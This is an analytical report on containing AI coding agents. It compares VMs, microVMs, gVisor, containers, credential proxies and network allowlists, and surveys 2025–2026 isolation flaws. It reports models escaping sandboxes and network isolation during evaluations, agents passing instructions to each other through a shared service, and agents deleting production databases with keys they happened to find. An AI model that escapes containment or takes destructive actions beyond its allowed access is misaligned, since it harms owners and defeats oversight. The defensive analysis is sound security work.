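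In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI calls for several independent controls for each security goal and warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It adds that the controls also need protection because models may attack them.

### Assuming that the agent is hostile

The first design principle in Podala Narasimha's framework is that "Every control must hold if the agent is fully adversary-controlled." Alice can test each of her controls against this principle. A prompt instruction to stay out of her SSH folder fails because a hijacked agent can ignore it. A rule in a settings file also fails if the agent can edit the file. Leaving the folder out of the virtual machine passes, as long as the virtual machine itself holds. Podala Narasimha counts defences in the prompt as "hygiene" because they make bad behaviour less likely but don't guarantee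 that it won't happen.

If an agent's credentials do not let it delete a production database, its reason for trying makes no difference, so the principle does not depend on models turning on their users. Podala Narasimha lists "benign failure", which involves no attacker, among the threats the design has to cover.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* similarly assumes that the agent is capable and persistent and should be treated like untrusted code. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from a broad view of the danger, but its definition of "escape" is useful. The definition covers seven kinds of behaviour, including breaking out onto the host, stealing credentials, publishing private data, connecting to neighbouring systems and running up bills. An agent inside a sound virtual machine could do the last four if its owner had given it the necessary access.

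The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives authorization as much weight as containment. In its example, an agent that handled gym reservations had permission to call a particular part of the booking system, but nothing limited whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox could not have fixed this, because the agent was supposed to contact the booking system. The booking system itself had to check which customer each request was for.

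Podala Narasimha also borrows the idea that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate or change something outside. Willison popularized this idea, and Meta turned it into its "Agents Rule of Two". For example, an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers doesn't need the company's cloud credentials. Without them, an attacker might still hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a report, but would gain much less.

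### The two failures of 2026

Until 2026, supporters of layered designs based their case mostly on experience with human attackers. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity, escaped an ordinary virtual machine in the firm's test. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their network isolation and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face and other companies.

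The Trail of Bits result comes from one developer's machine, and the tester had told the model to escape. It shows that such an escape is possible, but not how often an agent doing ordinary work would attempt one. The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although the tester thought it might have succeeded with more time.

The OpenAI case is more troubling in one respect, because nobody had asked the models to leave their environment. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the breach serious but said its immediate consequences were limited. It warned that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

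The two events concern different boundaries. A stronger hypervisor might have stopped the model in the Trail of Bits test, but it would not fix a weakness in a service that sandboxed code is allowed to contact. Improving either boundary alone would have left the other problem in place, which is good evidence for the layered approach.

### Schneier's and Green's readings

Bruce Schneier, a security writer who teaches at Harvard, took the Trail of Bits test as close to conclusive. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" and relied on a quotation from the firm for the argument. This conclusion is reasonable if it means that an ordinary virtual machine should not be the only barrier between a cyber-capable agent and something valuable. Given the Firecracker result, however, the test does not support extending it to every virtual machine.

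Trail of Bits does not advise giving up virtual machines. It recommends treating these agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled attackers who work on one target for a long time. It advises owners to choose virtualization software with few features, install updates quickly, and grant only the network access and credentials that a task needs. It also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a clean environment each time.

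In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve, which is that agents can influence each other (Green, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026). In the OpenAI incident, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a service they shared, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

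Green compares this with personal assistants that read and send email, chat messages and shared documents. A malicious message could take over one assistant, which would then send it to the next. Software that spreads itself this way is called a worm. Every sandbox along the route could work as designed, because the assistants are supposed to read and send messages.

Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown models will pass on self-copying instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild. If one appeared, a second virtual machine around each assistant would do little to slow it. Requiring a person to approve messages to new recipients would probably help more.

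### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first required all work in the affected research system to run in microVMs and temporarily blocked every outbound connection. Its longer-term design, published on August 26, 2026, keeps the separate sandboxes and requires untrusted or high-risk code from models to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.

Two independent sets of network controls limit what each OpenAI sandbox can contact, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. High-risk code cannot reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a caching service that OpenAI permits for specific tasks. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can contact. Neither the code in a sandbox nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

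OpenAI aims to ensure that compromising a single program or service is not enough to reach the internet or the company's other internal networks. According to its technical report, even an attacker who takes over an entire cluster should have few ways out, if any.

These boundaries can weaken over time, through a mistake in a firewall rule or through several harmless changes over a few weeks that together open a gap. OpenAI is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly and check whether the limits still hold. The tests cover software, supporting services and configuration together, because an attacker would combine weaknesses in all of them. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar demand in October for "limits we can test".

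Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI announced it, so the announcement is better evidence of what the company thinks it needs than of how well the design works. OpenAI also says the work took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. A small company could copy the basic structure of a microVM for generated code and a firewall outside it, but could not run constant automated attacks on its own systems as OpenAI does.

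*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some experts would go further and test the most capable models in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) had already described a proposed hypervisor called Guillotine that would combine an air gap with emergency fail-safes. An air gap could suit a laboratory that runs its own models, but not Alice's coding agent, whose runtime has to contact the model's provider at every step. The code the agent writes could still run offline.

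### Objections, and how well they are ageing

Critics of the layered approach can argue that these models and conditions were highly unusual. An internal research model working under reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for the July incident. The conditions also encouraged extreme measures, because the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the runtime and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT service, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

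That hundredfold reduction is large, but it comes from the model's instructions and the program around it, and someone running an openly available model can leave both out. It also matters less to a company with a million agent sessions than to Alice.

The point about unusual ability has become outdated faster. In August, OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reported in October that several groups had used GPT-5.6 Sol, not the specialized Cyber model, to find a critical flaw in widely used web software. On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor that the company calls "a major leap in security research". OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope its users set, which directly addresses the July behaviour. This training makes an escape attempt less likely, but under Podala Narasimha's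 principle the boundary still has to hold if the training fails.

Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed similar breaches during internal tests in July. Green suspects that the known cases are only a small part of the total.

A second objection concerns maintenance. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) uses the Trail of Bits test to argue for faster patching and simpler virtualization software. The Firecracker result supports simpler software, though one failed attempt is limited evidence. The evidence for faster patching is weaker, because the model in the Trail of Bits test escaped again after the tester had installed the available updates. Owners also cannot install a fix that does not exist yet, and more capable models shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use. In the case Mowshowitz describes, the developers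 had planned to distribute a fix before announcing the flaw, but the flaw became public more than six hours early.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so patching may improve too. This objection is stronger for a company that runs a stripped-down microVM service and updates it daily than for Alice, if her desktop virtual machine has shared folders and is a few months behind on updates.

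Horatau makes a related complaint, that the July incident was an operational failure and not a feat of AI, because OpenAI's sandbox was never designed for hostile code. That may well be right, but it hardly justifies trusting one boundary. Horatau recommends expecting the sandbox to fail and limiting what happens next.

The most practical objection is that people are worrying about the wrong threat. NVIDIA considers prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents. Injected instructions and ordinary mistakes usually don't involve a hypervisor. Someone with a day to work on security should probably remove credentials and restrict the network before comparing virtual machine monitors.

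This changes which layers come first more than it changes the case for having several. Narrow credentials and an outside firewall limit the damage from a confused agent as well as a hostile one, and the potential damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It also says that failures have become less likely over the same period, but that the most damage one could do keeps growing.

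Prompt injection may also become more dangerous as models grow more skilled. An attacker who hijacks a weak agent has to know how to get past its sandbox, but a sufficiently capable agent might work that out itself if the attacker supplies only the goal.

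## Whether a separate kernel makes the difference

People who favor laptop sandboxes and those who favor virtual machines agree that stray credentials and open networks are dangerous. They disagree about how much a separate kernel lowers the chance that hostile code reaches the host, and whether the gain justifies the extra start-up time, memory and upkeep. Nobody has published that probability for any design. The best substitutes are a comparison of what must fail in each design before hostile code reaches the host, and the public record of actual failures in 2025 and 2026.

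### What has to fail

Suppose Alice's agent installs a package written to take over the host.

| Design | What handles the package's system calls | What has to fail before it controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process under a policy (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The host's kernel, which also enforces the policy | The policy, or any part of the host's kernel that the policy leaves open |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, usually behind a standard filter | Any part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open, or the software that sets up containers |
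| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, for most calls | Usually gVisor's kernel and then the host's, or the software that sets up containers |
| MicroVM | The guest's kernel | The hypervisor, or the parts of the host's kernel that serve guests |

The guest's kernel is often not an extra barrier in a microVM, because agents often have administrator rights inside their virtual machine, as they do in Docker Sandboxes, and code with those rights can start attacking the hypervisor straight away. A microVM helps because it relies on much less code to contain the agent. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata's virtual machines for a similar reason, since the host's kernel still handles some of the calls made under gVisor.

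MicroVMs can be ranked above containers with fair confidence, because a flaw in a guest's kernel gives an attacker control of only that guest. The ranking isn't certain, since some host code serves only virtual machines and can't be reached from an ordinary container.

Seatbelt is harder to rank, and Prasakis writes that comparing it with a microVM would take a separate study. A policy on a shared kernel gives more protection the less it allows. If a program only has to decode an image, its policy can forbid nearly everything, leaving very little of the kernel open to attack. Codex and Claude Code have to run compilers, package managers and test suites, so their policies must allow much more. For a coding agent, a microVM is therefore probably the better protection against kernel flaws, but this conclusion is based on design, and nobody has tested it on a Mac.

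### Flaws in containers and the kernel they share

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three flaws on November 5, 2025 in runc, the program that Docker and many Kubernetes nodes use to start containers. Each could let code escape from a container. Vendors had known since October 16, and Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) delivered a fix on November 4. The update caused new faults in some packages, which Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) repaired on November 24. An operator who waited for the repaired update would have been exposed for 19 days after the disclosure.

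Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became public on April 29, 2026, allowed code in an ordinary container to take over the host. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, traces it to a module for hardware-accelerated cryptography, which few agents would need. Two more kernel flaws with similar consequences, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, followed within weeks. In 2018, two Google engineers still considered the container a boundary, though a weak one. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* now advise against relying on containers because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common", and recommend GKE Sandbox, Google's managed version of gVisor.

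By a rough count, Google published 14 such bulletins between February 9 and May 14, 2026, about Linux kernel flaws that could give an attacker administrator rights on its Kubernetes nodes. All 14 list GKE Sandbox as unaffected. This is the best public evidence that a separate kernel helps, although it comes from Google, which created gVisor.

The same 14 bulletins also support the case for relying on policies on a shared kernel. In Autopilot, the form of GKE in which Google manages the nodes, ordinary containers run with a standard system-call filter and limited privileges. Autopilot's default settings protected it from 12 of the 14 flaws, mostly because of those restrictions and in one case because its nodes use Google's own version of Linux. gVisor therefore protected against two more flaws than a well-configured container did over about three months. However, one of those two was Copy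 Fail, and an attacker needs only one flaw to succeed. A cluster that had switched the filter off would have gained much more from gVisor.

gVisor did not help with five flaws that Google announced on June 18, 2026 in containerd, the software that manages containers on a node. Google Cloud explains that containerd does some of the vulnerable work on the host before gVisor starts. An attacker would need permission to create pods, so these flaws mainly threaten a platform that lets people it does not trust submit their own, and much less a platform whose agents have no access to the API server.

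### Flaws in hypervisors

Three flaws in the virtual machine software KVM were reported in the second half of 2026. The first, Januscape, became public on July 6 and could let a guest compromise its host. Google paid $250,000 for a flaw of this kind, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The second followed in September and affected computers with ARM processors, as reported in The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026). In November, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), researchers used the third to read 127 GB of memory on a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

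Other hypervisors have had flaws too. The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write* (2026) describes two November flaws in Xen that exposed the memory of other guests and of the virtual machine that manages them. Broadcom, which owns VMware, released fixes for 23 flaws on November 24. *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some could let an attacker run code on hosts running ESX, VMware's server product. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026) also covers Workstation and Fusion, which people run on their own computers. Processors can also leak data across the boundary. Ubuntu's *CVE 2025 40300* describes VMScape, a 2025 flaw that might let a guest learn sensitive information from its host.

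The October flaw PwnEscape matters most here because it affected Firecracker microVMs that a company was already renting out as sandboxes. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher read host memory from inside Vercel's live service and took control of a host in the laboratory. Vercel said that nobody had shown access to customers' files or secrets, and there was no sign of real attacks. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covers a later demonstration. The earlier Trail of Bits test, in which a model escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not Firecracker, therefore now looks less reassuring.

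The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, and Firecracker worked as designed. On Linux, the host's kernel has to carry the guest's network traffic and manage the processor's guest mode, so at least there, Prasakis's claim that with a microVM "the host's kernel is not reachable" is too strong.

The three KVM flaws from July, September and November all depend on nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it. A host with nesting turned off was exposed to only one of the four Linux flaws described here that affected virtual machines in 2026, PwnEscape. Kata needs nested virtualization when Kubernetes runs on rented virtual machines, so an operator who uses Kata there to protect the nodes from the pods must also rely on a feature with a poor recent security record.

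The 14 kernel bulletins and the handful of hypervisor flaws don't give a meaningful ratio, because Google's list covers one product closely, while the hypervisor flaws come from several products and mostly from news reports. The pattern still suggests that an attacker has considerably fewer usable flaws against a microVM than against a loosely configured container.

The table lists the dates, severities and fixes. Severity numbers are scores out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how serious a flaw is, not how often such flaws occur. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) gives the runc scores, and AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* gives the affected versions. "GKE's own Linux" is Container-Optimized OS, which Google makes for its nodes.

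| Public | Flaw | Severity | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 5, 2025 | runc, three flaws | 7.3 for two of them | runc up to 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and 1.4.0-rc.2 | Ubuntu: the day before |
| Apr 29, 2026 | Copy Fail | 7.8 | Ubuntu before 26.04; GKE | GKE's own Linux: 5 days |
| By May 8, 2026 | Dirty Frag | Google: medium | GKE | GKE's own Linux: 44 days after Google's bulletin of May 11 |
| By May 14, 2026 | Fragnesia | Google: medium | GKE nodes with Ubuntu | 63 days after Google's bulletin |
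| By June 18, 2026 | containerd, five flaws | Google: high | GKE | GKE's own Linux: within 2 days of the bulletin; Ubuntu nodes took longer |
| July 6, 2026 | Januscape | 7.8 to 9.3, depending on who scored it | KVM on Intel and AMD, with nesting | Ubuntu: still pending after 5 days |
| Oct 15, 2026 | PwnEscape | 9.3 | Linux hosts that run virtual machines | Already in the main Linux kernel |
| Nov 24, 2026 | VMware, 23 flaws | 3.4 to 9.8 | ESX, Workstation, Fusion and others | Same day |

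Google Cloud's *Security patching* reserves "critical" for flaws that a remote attacker can easily exploit without logging in, so a flaw that requires code already running in a pod gets a lower rating. A "medium" rating may understate the danger for anyone who runs agents, because their pods are always running code of uncertain origin.

### Who has to install the fix

On a laptop, Alice or her employer has to install every fix. If her agent runs under bubblewrap or in a container on Linux, she updates the laptop's kernel and restarts. If it runs in a desktop virtual machine, she also has to update the virtualization program, and Broadcom offers no workaround for anyone who delays November's patches. Updating the guest does not protect the host from a hypervisor flaw. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, stresses that the Januscape fix must be applied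 to the hypervisor's kernel.

With a rented virtual machine, that kernel belongs to the provider, which is responsible for patching it. In July 2026, for example, Google Cloud told customers that it was applying Broadcom's patches for an earlier set of VMware flaws. If the provider is slow to patch, Alice can do little except move her agent elsewhere.

Cluster operators share the work of patching with their provider, and this is easy to get wrong. Exoscale's *SKS Node Templates update for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) announced new node images on May 8. Customers remained exposed until they had upgraded their clusters and replaced every node created before that afternoon. Google's customers likewise get fixes by moving to a new version of GKE. Replacing a node interrupts the pods on it, so an operator whose agents work for days at a time has a reason to delay.

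Administrators sometimes have to respond to a vulnerability before a patch is available. EGI (2026), a federation of European research computing centers, gave its members from July 7 to July 15 to deal with Januscape or risk suspension, although only some Linux distributions had fixed kernels at the time. Members without a fixed kernel could turn off nested virtualization, but this would break any service that needed it. OSG (2026), which serves research computing in the United States, reminded administrators that the new kernel would take effect only after a restart. Restarting a busy host requires moving or stopping every guest.

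### Who else is exposed

When Copy Fail appeared, Heidelberg University's *Service announcement* (2026) warned that machines with many users were particularly at risk. On Alice's own laptop, such a flaw matters mainly if she relies on bubblewrap or a container to restrict the agent, since an unrestricted agent already has access to her files and keys. On a shared node, the flaw also exposes the other teams' pods.

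MicroVMs don't remove this problem when many of them run on one machine. PwnEscape could crash a host and stop every sandbox on it, even if the attacker never read anyone's data. Arnold warns that Januscape might let one cloud customer compromise another's virtual machine at the same provider. When Alice moves her agent from a microVM on her laptop to one in the cloud, her personal files are no longer on the host, but the copy of her project now shares a machine with code that strangers' agents wrote.

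An operator can give each customer or team its own nodes, so that an escape stays within one organization. This leaves capacity unused, because one team's idle node cannot run another team's work.

### What the isolation costs

Start-up time matters more when a sandbox is used only briefly. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines ordinary Linux processes, was built for agents that run many short programs, such as a 50-millisecond Python calculation, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) starts a new Firecracker virtual machine for every job and cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds from earlier work on Firecracker. A 150-millisecond start-up would take three times as long as the Python calculation, but would not be noticeable in a half-hour coding session.

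*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead for healthcare agents that run on Kubernetes and call models through Amazon's Bedrock service. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The models took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the delay was at most about 1% of the response time. gVisor also added about 20% to 40% overhead to reading files in sequence. The paper describes this as acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

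That reasoning does not apply well to coding agents, which search large projects and compile them. If a build spends a minute reading files, a 20% to 40% overhead would add 12 to 24 seconds. Builds also open thousands of small files, and a sequential-read test does not measure how long that takes. A company should time its own build under gVisor before deciding.

Published memory figures for microVMs are older. In a 2020 AWS paper, Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker's memory overhead at about 3 MB per virtual machine, against about 131 MB for QEMU. Neither figure includes the memory the guest uses, which usually matters more. Ten containers on one host can share a single copy of a library in memory, while ten virtual machines normally load ten copies and run ten kernels. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, Alice would notice this duplication well before Firecracker's overhead.

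### Work that needs a graphics processor

Programs use a graphics processor through a driver, which is large and complicated software that normally runs partly inside the host's kernel. Code in an ordinary container sends its requests to that driver. gVisor supports some NVIDIA processors, but it forwards many of the requests to the same driver, so generated code may still be able to exploit a flaw there. gVisor's separate kernel therefore protects the host much less than usual when code uses a graphics processor.

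A virtual machine can provide stronger isolation if the host gives it the whole graphics card. The driver then runs in the guest, and a hardware unit called an IOMMU stops the card from accessing the host's memory. But nothing outside that guest can use the card in the meantime, which is expensive with data-center hardware, although owners can divide some models among several guests. The operator must also make sure that no data from one session remains on the card for the next.

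Firecracker and Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes do not offer this, so the operator needs a larger hypervisor such as QEMU. That brings back much of the device code that AWS removed to make Firecracker safer.

Most coding agents avoid the difficulty because the model runs on the provider's hardware and the generated code needs only an ordinary processor. It is an obstacle for agents that train models or process video. These agents could do their other work in a microVM and send only the GPU jobs to a separate machine that holds no one else's data.

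### A comparison that would settle it

Researchers could run the same coding agent in all four designs on the same hardware, with each design set up as its maker recommends for unattended work. They could check whether code in each sandbox could have exploited each relevant flaw published over two years. They should also count the days until ordinary users had installed the fix, because a strong boundary that people patch slowly may protect them less than a weaker one that updates automatically. Google's bulletins already provide some of this data for containers and gVisor. For Macs, researchers would have to compare the flaws in Apple's kernel that code can still reach under Codex's policy with the flaws in Apple's virtualization framework.

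A study of published flaws would miss those nobody has found yet, so it should also include attacks on each design with equal budgets. Vercel's million-dollar challenge came closer to this than the Trail of Bits test, which had one tester and one machine. The researcher who found PwnEscape used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning, so it is now practical to attack each design with the same model, instructions and computing time. If Seatbelt held out as long as a microVM under those conditions, Alice would have little reason to run a second operating system on her Mac just to get a separate kernel.

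## What passes through the boundary by design: files, credentials and network access

An agent running under a separate kernel can still use any access its owner grants on purpose. A coding agent needs the project's files, and often a credential to run the tests and a network connection to download packages. If the agent is hijacked, even a flawless hypervisor cannot stop it from deleting the files in a writable folder, using a key the owner has put inside the machine, or sending source code to an address the owner permits.

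Some engineers therefore think the choice of host matters less than what the owner gives the agent access to. Documentation from Anthropic and Docker gives this view some support. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any sandbox with a writable project leaves the code open to changes. Docker's list of what crosses the boundary of its microVMs includes the project folder, approved network connections, the tools of MCP servers, and a store of "skills", which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse.

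### Project files that other programs run later

If the agent breaks the code, Alice can usually restore an earlier version from Git. She may find it harder to notice a change to a file that controls what other programs do. A `Makefile`, for example, lists the commands that build a project. If an agent in a virtual machine adds a command to it, that command will run outside the virtual machine, with Alice's full permissions, the next time she builds the project on her laptop.

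Docker names several kinds of file that work this way:

- Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when someone commits or pushes
- build files, such as a `Makefile` or the scripts in `package.json`
- editor settings, which can start a task when someone opens the folder
- settings for coding agents, which can define commands that run at launch
- settings for continuous integration (CI), the servers that automatically build and test each change

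Changes to Git hooks are easy to miss because Git keeps hooks in the `.git` folder, which `git diff` leaves out. Docker tells users to check the hooks separately.

CI settings can take effect as soon as someone pushes a branch, but many teams review a branch only before merging it. In a Claude Code cloud session, the agent pushes its branch before Alice reads it. A company whose CI servers hold deployment keys should therefore withhold those keys from unreviewed branches.

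On a laptop, Codex and Claude Code protect some of these files by making Git hooks and their own settings read-only. They can't do the same for build files, because agents often need to edit them. In Docker's clone mode, a planted hook would stay in the virtual machine, because Alice fetches only commits, which don't include hooks. A changed `Makefile` would still arrive in an ordinary commit.

Alice therefore has to read the changes before she builds, commits or pushes, and preferably before she opens the folder in an editor that runs tasks automatically. Docker recommends treating them like a pull request (a proposed change) from an untrusted contributor. She can also run the build inside the virtual machine, so that any command she missed runs there too.

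The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that in July 2026 Pillar Security disclosed weaknesses in how Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity separate an agent from its host, and that most have since been fixed.

Some package managers save disk space with hard links, which give the same file more than one name. Docker warns that if the agent edits a hard-linked file in Alice's writable project folder, the file also changes under its other name, even if that name is outside the project. Clone mode prevents this by making the original folder read-only.

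The skills store can connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. An agent that can write to the store can change a script that another agent later runs in a different sandbox. Docker's overview lists the default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so users should check the setting.

### Keys, short-lived tokens and credential proxies

The simplest way to give an agent a key is to put it in a file or an environment variable. Every command the agent runs can then read it, including the install script of an unreviewed package. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* warns users not to store secrets in the variables of a Claude Code cloud environment, because any command and anyone else who uses that environment can read most of them.

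According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's tools, then removes them before the agent starts. This works for the password to a private package server, but not for a database key, which the tests need while the agent is working.

A short-lived, scoped token is a key that expires soon and permits only certain actions. The agent can still read and leak it, but whoever receives it can do less with it, and for less time. Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that work with only one service. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the paper suggests that a gateway exchange the person's token for a weaker one that names both the person and the agent. The service then allows only actions that both are permitted to take.

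Token expiry helps against theft but does little against accidents, since an agent can delete a database in seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Preventing such a deletion requires a token with a narrower scope.

With a credential proxy, such as the one SideKernel runs on the Mac, the agent does not hold the key. Prasakis notes one exception, which is that if Alice first signs in from inside the sandbox, the login exists there briefly until SideKernel moves it to the Mac and deletes the copy. SideKernel handles only the Claude login, so Alice would still have to put a database key in the guest herself. Docker's proxy can also add other keys that she stores on the laptop.

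The GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions keeps Alice's GitHub token out of the virtual machine and limits what the agent can do with it. Git in the virtual machine uses a limited credential instead. When the agent pushes a branch, the proxy checks this credential, replaces it with her token and passes the request on. The proxy blocks GitHub API requests for repositories that are not part of the session. It also blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch.

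The proxy doesn't control which branches the agent can change, so the agent could push changes to the main branch. Anthropic advises users to protect important branches with GitHub's rules. It also says companies have to use GitHub's settings to control which repositories their staff can open in a cloud session.

Alice can accidentally bypass the protection by adding her own GitHub token to the environment's settings. Claude Code passes that token unchanged into the virtual machine, where any command can read it.

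For other services, Anthropic offers "network secrets". Alice stores a key and lists the websites it is for, and a proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine. Listing a website also lets the session reach it, even if the network settings would otherwise block it. The service must accept connections from the public internet, so many internal services won't work.

This design works poorly for database passwords because the proxy typically adds a key to the header of a web request, while most database programs sign in through their own protocols. A company could build a proxy for the database's protocol or give each session a temporary database account. For tests, it is usually easier to avoid using the real database.

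A proxy prevents an agent from copying a key but not from using it. If the key permits deletion and the proxy adds the key to every request, the agent can delete anything the key allows. The GitHub proxy is safer because it also rejects some requests.

A harmless-looking permission can have wide effects. Claude Code's auto-fix feature can reply to reviewers through the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that some companies run tools that deploy infrastructure when a certain comment appears, so a reply could trigger a deployment. This would happen without any key leaving Anthropic's servers, and with the virtual machine working as designed.

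### What an allowlist checks

Most allowlists for agents check only the website's name. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the name of the site, which the proxy checks against its list. If the proxy allows the connection, only the program and the website can read the traffic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's proxy on a laptop works this way, so it cannot distinguish a request for documentation from an upload of Alice's source code to the same site.

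A company can route the agent's traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The proxy can allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads, and record what the agent sent. The company has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, and some programs may reject it. The proxy also decrypts every password that passes through it, so it needs careful protection.

When the proxy checks only names, the safety of the list depends on how many people share each name. Allowing the address of one company's test server gives access only to that server, but `github.com` hosts code from millions of accounts, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can give data a way out. Docker makes a similar point about its own default list, which includes `*.googleapis.com`. The asterisk matches any name with that ending, so the entry covers many Google services besides the AI ones an agent might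 need. Docker suggests that users review the list and remove what they don't use.

The default list of allowed domains for Claude Code's cloud sessions has more than 100 entries, including `*.googleapis.com` and `*.amazonaws.com`. Amazon's customers run services and store files under the second name, so the name doesn't identify who controls the data there. Anthropic includes these names because ordinary projects depend on them, and a shorter list would interrupt more work. Alice can turn the default list off and enter only the sites her project needs.

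Small differences in notation change which sites Codex permits. `example.com` matches only that name, `*.example.com` matches the names under it, and `**.example.com` matches both. `*` on its own permits every public website the user has not blocked. Codex also refuses a permitted name if it leads to a private address, such as that of a server on the office network, unless the user has made an exception for local addresses.

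Package registries are a hard case because agents need them, but almost anyone can publish to a public one. A network rule that allows a registry by name doesn't separate safe packages from unsafe ones. A company can reduce this risk by running an internal server that offers only packages it has approved. That server also needs protection, since the July incident at OpenAI involved a weakness in a service that sandboxed code was allowed to contact.

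The connection to the model usually has to stay open as well, because the agent cannot work without the model's replies. Claude Code's cloud sessions can still reach Anthropic's service with network access turned off, and Anthropic acknowledges that this connection "may allow data to exit the VM". SideKernel's internet-blocking switch makes the same exception.

An owner can keep generated code from using this route by running the agent runtime separately from that code. The provider still receives the prompts, so a company that cannot accept that has to run a model on its own machines.

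Some traffic bypasses the allowlist. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub requests go through the GitHub proxy, and traffic from connectors, which link a session to services such as a company's chat or documents, goes through Anthropic's servers. Both still work when the network is set to "None". Codex normally answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can look things up while its commands stay offline. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hidden instructions on live pages, but still advises users to distrust the results.

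The University of Cambridge, which does not sell any of these products, concluded from its trial of Docker Sandboxes that a short allowlist reduces the ways data can leave, but that an agent can still misuse a service on the list. It also concluded that isolation does not show whether the agent's code is safe to merge.

### Accidents with access the agent already had

In April 2026, a startup called PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). The agent responsible was running in Cursor, a code editor, and using a Claude Opus model. It found a key in the code it was searching, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). The founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, while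 many people online blamed Crane.

A virtual machine or pod would probably not have saved the data. The key was in the code, and the agent needed the code for its task, so both would have been inside the boundary. An allowlist that left out the database might have helped. Keeping the key out of the code, or storing the backups where that key could not delete them, would have been more reliable.

A similar accident followed in July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. The agent's host again made little difference, because the agent's login allowed it to destroy the production database. If the login had worked only on the test database, the same mistake would have caused an error message instead of data loss.

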